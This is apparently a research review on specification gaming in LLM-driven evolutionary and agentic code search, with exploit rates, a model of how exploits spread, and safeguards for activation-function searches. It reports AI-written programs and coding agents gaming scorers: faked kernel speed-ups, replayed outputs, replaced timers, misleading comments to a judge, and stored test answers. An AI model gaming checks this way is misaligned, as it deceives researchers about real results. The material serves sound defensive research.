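Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, provide a count of runs, which most accounts of exploits lack. They examined 600 logged runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 runs for each combination of five tasks and three search strategies. For two of the tasks, they reran the leading programs to check how much of the job each one had done.

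| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that misstated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language-model requests | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
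| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The other two, which scored the geometry problems, first checked that each answer was valid, and no exploits were found there.

The false prices were the hardest to catch. The scorer calculated a transfer plan's cost from network data that the program itself had submitted, so a plan could deliver everything and still be priced at a fraction of its true cost. Running the program again reproduced the false price, so the researchers had to compare the submitted network with the real one.

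An exploit that rarely wins a single run can still dominate a study, because researchers usually report the best of many runs. In transaction scheduling, 3 of 120 runs ended with an exploit, or 2.5%. If that rate applied to every run independently, the chance of at least one exploit among 40 runs would be

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64

In transaction scheduling, a strategy called AdaEvolve appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06. Independent sampling asks the language model for separate programs without showing it earlier ones. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, the factor fell to 1.02. The 8,000 independent samples apparently contained no comparable exploit, since otherwise the original factor would have been close to 1. Repeated selection and editing may therefore have produced an exploit that single attempts missed.

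The rates depend on the language model as well as the scorer. These runs used GPT-5 mini. When the researchers repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedules they checked were complete, though three transfer plans still misstated their prices.

### Candidates that reach the scoring code

A scorer can also fail when a candidate changes how the scoring works. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The paper describes reward hacking (another name for specification gaming) as a frequent failure but gives no rate. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

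AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but a candidate can still supply its own score. Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible set of points and scores each answer by its length. In Python, `len(answer)` runs code that belongs to the answer. An ordinary list's code counts its items, but a candidate can return a custom list whose code reports a million items, whatever it contains.

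Programs that train neural networks can be gamed in a similar way. *Progress over Points* (2025) evolved about 900 programs for training a small language model quickly to a target loss, a measure of prediction error. Some gamed the task by changing core scientific logic. A program that defines its own loss can lower its reported loss without improving its predictions, so the evaluator substitutes its own loss function. An activation search that let candidates rewrite the training program would have the same problem.

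The best-known case is the "AI CUDA Engineer," which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system combined evolution with language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and the company claimed that they ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside analysts could not reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let kernels avoid the check for correct results.

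In a later paper, Lange and colleagues tried to repair the benchmark. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that Lange's team found kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some had fixed outputs for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about the network's weights. These fake speed-ups overlap with the range the company had advertised, so the size of a speed-up could not show whether it was real.

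Language models can produce such exploits without evolution. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), AI agents wrote kernels for a benchmark, and the checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common exploit was using lower numerical precision than the task required. Another 134 submissions replaced the timing functions, and 67 saved the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during the speed test. The benchmark was not an evolutionary search, so these figures indicate what exploits a language model may introduce into one before selection begins.

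Free code also makes it easier to build details of the selection set into a candidate, whereas a 35-bit activation formula has no room for them. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the code that surrounds a language model and guides it in repairing security flaws. One search method repeatedly produced versions tailored to the particular flaws in the selection tasks. One of them was written as if every flaw were the same kind of memory error, reached through the same text-decoding routine. Such code is specialised, but it does repair the selection tasks, so it need not exploit any bug in the scorer.

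### Judges that read what the candidate says

Some searches use a second model as the judge, and candidates can then raise their scores through their wording. In one of two cases that Dharna and colleagues describe, a team led by Mikayel Samvelyan evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could find its weaknesses. The fitness was the probability that a classifier assigned to the answer being unsafe.

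The search found prompts so strange that they caused errors in the classifier as well as the target. The classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled up with prompts that did not elicit unsafe answers. The team switched to a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to exploit.

The second case involved ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The goal was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of skills. In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the writing model began to add comments saying that simple code required advanced skills, and the labelling model copied these claims into its labels. Most of the archive's slots filled up, and the collection looked far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by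 hiding the comments from the labelling model.

Neither a physics simulator nor a search that scores activation functions by test accuracy has this weakness, because a candidate's score cannot depend on its description. The comments in Vitvitskyi and colleagues' functions contain grand claims about chaos and phase-locking, but the evaluator measured only the network's error.

### How an exploit spreads

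In LLM-driven search, candidates have many more ways to reach the scorer, and an exploit has an extra way to spread. Both problems existed before language models wrote the candidates. The candidate that deleted its target files had already reached its evaluator, and Feldt's exploit took over a population in the 1990s.

Specification gaming comes mainly from selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping the high scorers can be enough to concentrate the search on a scorer's weakness, even if the optimiser has no representation of that weakness. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

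A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Let p be the share of candidates that contain the exploit. Suppose that the search picks each of them as a parent w times as often as an ordinary candidate, and that a fraction h of their children keep the exploit. If ordinary parents never produce it, the share in the next generation is

p′ = h × wp/(wp + 1 − p)

The fraction on the right is the chance that a parent contains the exploit. In Oved and colleagues' scheduling task, the exploit scored 21,277, against about 4,400 for the best complete schedules. A search that chose parents in proportion to their scores would therefore pick it about five times as often. With w = 5, h = 0.9 and one exploit among 40 candidates, the share grows as follows:

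| Generation | Share with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 81% |

The exploit's share then levels off at (hw − 1)/(w − 1), or 87.5%. While the exploit is rare, its share multiplies by about hw each generation, so it spreads if hw is greater than 1 and tends to die out otherwise. h is close to zero for luck with the random seed, but children inherit an exploit because it is written into the code.

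Real searches can be slower than this model because they often choose parents partly for variety. But in the worst of Oved and colleagues' scheduling runs, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all differently written versions of the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level. A search that measures variety by the text or length of the code could count these programs as different ideas and keep many of them.

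Exploits can also spread through the prompt. In Poudel and colleagues' setup, OpenEvolve showed the language model the parent program along with three to five others, chosen for high scores or for variety. A language model editing a program without an exploit can therefore copy one from the examples. In the simple model, ordinary parents can then produce the exploit too, which speeds up its spread. OpenEvolve also divides its population into separate groups, called islands, but periodically moves programs between them, so isolation only delays an exploit's spread. Nobody appears to have measured how much each route contributes.

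An exploit can also make the search lose a genuine discovery. In one 1,500-round run by Poudel and colleagues, the best program at round 1,073 used the same three signals as their main policy and scored within about half a point of it. By round 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache had taken the top spot with a score of about 96. The search did not retain the earlier program, so the researchers had to go back to the middle of the run to report it.

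## Which safeguards carry over to a search for network components?

Most safeguards protect against only one of the three failures: exploits, luck or specialisation. A search for activation functions mainly needs protection against luck and specialisation, because short pointwise formulas leave little room for exploits. Many of the safeguards come from robotics, electronics and hyperparameter tuning, so their value for an activation search is often an estimate.

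### Untouched test images

If a search never uses CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the winner's score on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. Holding out these images corrects the reported accuracy but not the choice of winner, because the search may already have discarded a better function.

Using the test set once also means testing only one function on it. Given the earlier correlation of 0.6 between networks' errors, the luck specific to each function has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. A researcher who tested ten equally good finalists and reported the best would overstate its accuracy by about 1.54 × 0.16 ≈ 0.25 points on average. That is more than the 0.1 points by which Bingham and colleagues' best evolved function beat ReLU on CIFAR-10.

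In 2018, Lévesque tested the use of an extra selection set, reserved for choosing among the finalists, while tuning support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on 118 datasets. According to Schneider and colleagues, the extra set made the chosen classifiers worse on new data because it left less data for the search. The loss might be smaller on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, but a researcher can avoid it by choosing among the finalists on new splits of those images.

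### Retraining with new seeds

Retraining a function with several seeds and averaging the scores reduces seed luck. Reliability, the share of a measured lead that is real, shows how much this helps. The earlier example had a variance of 0.0144 for true quality, 0.0036 for image luck and 0.0220 for seed luck. Averaging k runs divides only the seed luck by k:

reliability = 0.0144/(0.0144 + 0.0036 + 0.0220/k)

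| Training runs per function | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 |

Retraining cannot raise the reliability above 0.80 in this example, because every run uses the same selection images. It also doesn't remove exploits or specialisation.

Training all 320 candidates five times would take 1,280 extra runs. Retraining only the top ten five times takes 50 runs, and most of the benefit comes from those ten. Full-length retraining also reveals functions that only work in short trials. Two of Bingham and colleagues' six evolved winners did no better than guessing when retrained at full length.

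### Discarding old candidates

Aging evolution removes candidates by age instead of by score, so those with lucky scores don't stay in the population for long. *Lessons from the Clustering Analysis of a Search Space* (2021) describes the procedure. The program trains and scores a random population, then draws a few candidates at random and picks the best as a parent. It mutates the parent, scores the child, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

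Suppose the population has 40 members and the program draws ten of them, with replacement, to choose each parent. The top scorer has a 1 − (39/40)¹⁰ ≈ 22% chance of being drawn each time, so it produces about nine of the next 40 children. It then leaves the population, even if it still has the highest score. Its descendants are scored in new training runs, so they don't inherit any part of its score that came from a lucky seed.

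*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) introduced the method for designing whole networks and reports that it improved on standard tournament selection, which has no age limit. It compares removal by age to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The improvement shows that the method searches well, but not how much of the benefit came from removing networks that had scored well by luck.

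Aging requires no extra training, but it can discard the best function. A log of all candidates solves that problem if the researcher retrains any function taken from it, because choosing by the highest recorded score would again favor lucky training runs. Aging also does little against functions that happen to suit the images used for scoring or that exploit the benchmark, because their children inherit these traits.

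### Changing the selection images

A search normally scores every candidate on the same selection images. It could instead randomly re-split the training and selection images for each candidate. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) analyses when this helps.

Suppose a search selects on 5,000 of 50,000 images. With a new draw for each candidate, two selection sets share only about a tenth of their images. In Nagler and colleagues' analysis, this reduces the correlation between two candidates' errors to a tenth of its former value, so 0.6 becomes 0.06. The overstatement for the best of 320 equally good candidates then rises:

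fixed images: 2.9 × 0.36 × √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.66 points

reshuffled images: 2.9 × 0.36 × √(1 − 0.06) ≈ 1.01 points

Reshuffling the images for each candidate makes the winner's score less accurate, because candidates no longer share the same easy and difficult images. It can still improve the choice of winner. A fixed set of images may happen to be hard for a whole group of similar, good candidates, which then lose to a worse group, whereas reshuffling will probably give at least one of the good candidates a favourable set.

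Nagler and colleagues tested this reasoning in 10,000 simulated searches for each combination of conditions. Reshuffling helped when the candidates' true quality differed little and their errors were not strongly correlated. It hurt when the errors were strongly correlated, because a fixed set then ranks candidates well even if all their scores are too high or too low. They also predict that reshuffling has almost no effect on cross-validation, which uses every image for validation once, no matter how the program splits the data.

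Results on real data are mixed. Lévesque found slightly lower error with reshuffling, both with Bayesian optimisation and with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method for tuning numbers. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% across all their random searches. But reshuffling lowered the odds by 23% when they used a single validation set and a score that measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Reshuffling also produced better winners in that setting, although the gap between their validation and test scores grew, as expected from the calculation above.

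For a genetic algorithm, it seems better to draw new images for each generation than for each candidate. Candidates in the same generation are then compared on the same images, so none gets an easier set, and children can't benefit much from images that happened to favor their parents. Nagler and colleagues cite a 2022 evolutionary search by Larcher and Barbosa that reshuffled its data after every generation. However, any parent kept for the next generation needs retraining, because its network may have trained on some of the new selection images.

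Ng proposed another safeguard against luck in 1997. His method estimates how many candidates a search can compare before it starts to overfit, then picks one that scores somewhat below the top. Schneider and colleagues note that the method assumes independent candidates, so it suits random search but not a genetic algorithm.

### Test sets that reveal less

A test set can also remain reliable under repeated use if each use reveals little about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes Thresholdout, a program that controls the researcher's access to the held-out data. It compares a model's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with added noise. It can return held-out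 scores only a limited number of times before the held-out data are used up.

Neural networks often fit their training images almost perfectly, so the training and holdout scores would nearly always differ, and Thresholdout would soon reach its limit on the number of answers it can give. In an activation search, it would make more sense to compare the score on the selection images with the score on a separate held-out set.

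*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The rule reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.5 points and a best score of 93.0%, the rule returns 93.0% for a submission that scores 93.3%. Blum and Hardt report that the method resisted deliberate attacks and remained useful on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

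The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to confirm the small differences between activation functions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to keep the error within ε grows like M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a competitor holds. With 10,000 images and one account, the error bound is about 4.6 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier bound for Bingham and colleagues' 3,456 small formulas was tighter, at 2.4 points, and did not require hiding any scores. Running several searches against the same images, each with its own leaderboard, would weaken the Ladder's guarantee further because each search acts like another account.

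A genetic algorithm also needs to rank all its candidates to choose parents, and the Ladder would give most of them the same score. The Ladder could still be used to monitor progress by testing one leading candidate per generation, which takes only eight requests in an eight-generation search.

### Varying the conditions of the trial

To protect against specialisation, a search must score candidates under more than one set of conditions. In robotics, researchers began by adding noise to their simulations. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They measured how much its sensors and motors varied, then evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, the measured amount or twice that amount. They did five runs at each noise level for each of two tasks, or 30 runs in all.

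The researchers loaded the evolved controllers onto a real Khepera robot and judged how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match depended on how much noise the simulation included and was very good at realistic levels. The grading was subjective, and they warn that a Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. Still, the experiment suggests that simulated variation should resemble what a design will face in use.

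Activation functions are used under different training settings, such as learning rates and initial weights. A function that wins because it is steep would lose much of that advantage if the search also tried a higher learning rate. The search should test every candidate at the same two or three learning rates. If it drew one at random for each candidate, a function could win because it got a favourable rate.

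Circuits can specialise to their physical surroundings too. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit had adapted to one small part of one chip. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a later attempt to evolve robust circuits by testing candidates on several chips at different temperatures, so that a circuit that relies on the quirks of one chip scores poorly on the others. Engineers usually add spare parts to equipment that must survive faults. Thompson's *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* instead proposes making fault tolerance part of the task, so that evolution favours designs that are insensitive to faults.

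Testing a network component in several networks is the equivalent of testing an evolved circuit on several chips. *Evolving Normalization-Activation Layers* (2020) searched for layers that combine an activation function with normalisation, which rescales the values passing through a network. The search tested each candidate layer in several network designs to favour layers that generalise.

In Bingham's PANGAEA results, averaging accuracy across the three networks would have ruled out the function selected on the ten-layer network, which averaged 45.9% compared with 71.8% for ReLU. It would not have ruled out the function selected on ResNet-v1-56, which averaged 71.9% despite trailing ReLU by more than a point on the ten-layer network. Ranking candidates by their worst result relative to ReLU would have put both functions well below log(σ(x)), whose worst result was only 0.06 points behind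 ReLU.

Testing each candidate on three networks instead of one triples the computation it needs. With a fixed amount of computation, the search can try about 107 candidates instead of 320. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 107 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.9 for the best of 320. The search therefore loses about an eighth of its selection strength, which seems a reasonable trade for avoiding a function that fails on two of the three networks.

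### Blocking exploits before they start

The simplest protection against exploits is to restrict candidates, for example to pointwise formulas built from a fixed list of operations. This rules out some potentially useful components, such as layers that combine activation with normalisation. It also doesn't prevent specialisation, as Vitvitskyi and colleagues' GMTU showed.

Output checks catch faults that the restriction doesn't prevent. Before training, the program can evaluate each formula at points between −100 and 100, at the network's numerical precision, and reject it if any output or slope is undefined or infinite. This check would have exposed the overflow in one of the formulas that failed in Bingham and colleagues' search. After training, the program should confirm that the network gave a valid label for every selection image. These checks take almost no time, but they catch only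 the faults that somebody anticipated.

Candidates that include training code need stronger limits. The evaluator in *Progress over Points* fixes the loss function, the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation sequences, and overrides any changes a program makes to them. Fixing the loss function prevents the search from discovering a better one. The paper suggests that future evaluators could instead check whether a new loss is mathematically equivalent to the original. A search for activation functions loses nothing from such limits if each candidate is only a formula and the evaluator controls the data, seeds and training schedule.

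### Finding exploits after they appear

If candidates are long programs, a second language model can review them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, a system in which one agent writes programs and another inspects each program after scoring. Vesper excludes any suspected exploit from the pool of parents.

The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii. They ran each condition twice. In some conditions, the writing agent could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The table gives the best scores after the researchers removed all those above 3.

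| Writing model | Database | Programs flagged | Best score with reviewer | Best score without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the reviewer, GPT-5.2-codex produced scores above ten billion. The paper concludes that the reviewer improved the search for this model, but the best valid score was higher without the reviewer in three of the four comparisons and equal in the other. Reviewing also used up tokens. With GPT-5.2-codex and no database, the system produced 338 programs with the reviewer and 452 without it. Vesper draws 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring programs, which may have kept valid solutions in use even when exploits had the top scores.

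A simple calculation would have caught the most extreme exploits. The circles don't overlap, so their total area, πΣr², is at most 1. The square of a sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares, so

Σr ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

A valid solution therefore cannot score above 2.88. Rejecting scores above that limit takes almost no computation, but it misses an exploit that scores, say, 2.7. Only a reviewer or a direct check of the circles could catch that exploit.

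In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared ways of detecting exploits. They gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests, and hid up to ten tests per problem. The experiment involved no evolution, but a search over programs could use the same methods.

Hidden tests caught solutions that had stored the answers to the visible tests, but three of Claude Code's incomplete solutions passed both sets. A few legitimate solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or mishandled an unusual case. Monitoring the test files also raised false alarms. Gemini deleted the testing script in six cases, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct in all six.

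Language-model judges were best at detecting exploits. On problems with clear requirements, human review found no errors by two judges and one by GPT-5. However, the comparison had only 12 confirmed exploits among 308 submissions, too few to rank the better judges. People mainly reviewed submissions that at least one method had flagged, so they probably would not have counted an exploit that every method missed.

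A person can review an activation search without a language model, because an activation formula usually fits on one line and a plot of its output and slope takes a few seconds to make. Reading the winning formulas also reveals duplicates, such as the disguised Softplus among Bingham's. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so Bäuerle and colleagues built tools to make inspection manageable. Users run the starting program and scoring code in a short trial before the full search, and a critique agent scans the setup for known ways of gaming the score.

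### When a safeguard becomes part of the score

A safeguard that guides selection can't also serve as an independent check. If a search rejects functions that fail on ResNet, it favours functions that work on ResNet. This is useful, and Thompson had this use in mind for fault tolerance. But success on ResNet then no longer shows that a function works on networks the search didn't use. Ofria's organisms were an extreme case, because they behaved differently in the environment that tested them.

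In the earlier model of an exploit's spread, its share at first multiplies by about hw each generation, the selection advantage w times the chance h that a child keeps it. If an imperfect reviewer removes a fraction c of the copies, the multiplier becomes

(1 − c)hw

With the earlier values of w = 5 and h = 0.9, the reviewer must catch more than 78% of copies to stop the spread. Suppose the exploit can be written in an obvious way or an obscure way, and the reviewer catches 90% of the obvious copies but only 30% of the obscure ones. The obvious version has a multiplier of 0.45 and dies out, while the obscure version has a multiplier of 3.15 and spreads. The search has then selected for exploits that the reviewer misses, although no candidate was trying to hide anything.

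At least one check should stay out of the search until the end. For an activation function, this could be the test images together with a network that the search never used. The check becomes part of selection if researchers change the search because the winner failed it and then use the same check again.

| Safeguard | Luck | Specialisation | Exploits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set, used once | Corrects the reported score | No | Only flaws in the selection data | Images |
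| Retraining with new seeds | Reduces seed luck | No | No | Training runs |
| Aging evolution | Removes old lucky scores | No | No | Can discard good functions |
| New split each generation | Limits inherited image luck | No | No | Retraining any parents kept |
| Limited-feedback test set | Limits adaptation to the images | No | No | Hides small gains |
| Varied training settings | No | To the settings tried | Only fragile ones | Training runs |
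| Several networks | Reduced by averaging | To the networks tried | No | Training runs |
| Pointwise formulas only | Limits the number of candidates | No | Prevents most | Excludes some useful layers |
| Output checks | No | No | Known faults only | Very little |
| Settings fixed by the evaluator | No | No | Prevents changes to those settings | Freedom to improve them |
| Second agent as reviewer | No | Sometimes | Those it recognises | Tokens and wrong verdicts |
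| Reading the winners | No | Sometimes | Those a person recognises | Time |

### A protocol for 320 candidates on CIFAR-10

The following design combines the safeguards that suit a search for pointwise functions. Its numbers are a reasonable starting point, but nobody has tested this exact combination.

| Stage | Functions | Images for training and scoring | Training runs per function |
|---|---|---|---|
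| Search | 8 generations of 40 | 45,000 and 5,000, redrawn each generation | 1 short run on each of 2 networks |
| Choice of winner | 10 finalists, ReLU, Swish and GELU | 45,000 and 5,000, in 5 new splits | 5 full runs on each of 2 networks |
| Final test | The winner and the best standard function | 50,000 and the 10,000 test images | 20 full runs on each of 3 networks |

The evaluator accepts only formulas built from a fixed list of operations, and rejects any whose output is undefined or infinite for some input between −100 and 100. It uses each accepted function to train two small networks of different design, such as ResNet-20 and a small VGG, for 20 epochs. In every generation, it also trains each network three times with ReLU. A candidate's fitness is the smaller of its two leads over ReLU's average, so a large lead on one network can't offset a poor result on the other.

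The six best functions become parents. The next generation contains a copy of each parent and 34 new children, all trained from scratch with new seeds on a new split. Rescoring every function in each generation gives the benefit of aging without immediately losing good formulas. If a formula appears in several generations, the researcher averages its results.

After the last generation, the researcher reads and plots the leading formulas, removes duplicates and rescaled versions of known functions, and keeps the ten best that remain. The researcher then trains networks with each of these finalists and each of the three standard functions, in five runs of 200 epochs. Each run uses a different split, and the five splits are the same for every function. The selection sets don't overlap, so each function is tested on 25,000 images in total. Some of those images guided the search, so the scores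 can be used to choose a winner but not to report its accuracy. Differences of about 0.1 points are within the noise, so the researcher chooses the shorter formula when scores are that close.

For the final test, the winner and the best standard function train on all 50,000 images with 20 seeds each. The third network, perhaps a small vision transformer, was not used in the search. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.15 points between seeds, the lead on each network has a standard error from seed luck of 0.15 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.05 points. If each function's image luck has a standard deviation of 0.06 points, that contributes 0.06 × √2 ≈ 0.08 points, for a combined standard error of about 0.1. A lead of less than 0.2 points is therefore inconclusive, and more seeds would barely help. To claim that the function is useful beyond CIFAR-10, the researcher would also need to test it, unchanged,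 on another dataset.

Checking the winner takes more computing power than finding it. The search takes 688 short runs, including those for ReLU, and together these equal about 69 full runs. The later stages take 250 full runs. Researchers with less computing power could keep five finalists instead of ten, which would save 50 runs.

The search stops after eight generations, even if the latest scores look promising. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule that stops a Bayesian search early. When overtuning occurred, the rule reduced the relative loss from it by about a quarter. They consider that benefit fairly small and warn that stopping too soon can miss better candidates. A fixed limit is simpler and prevents anyone from choosing to stop when scores happen to be high by chance.

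The one exception is that a researcher who finds an exploit repairs the evaluator and restarts the search from the beginning, because other candidates may have inherited the exploit. The final test has no such exception, so if the winner fails it, the researcher reports the failure and uses new test images for any new search.
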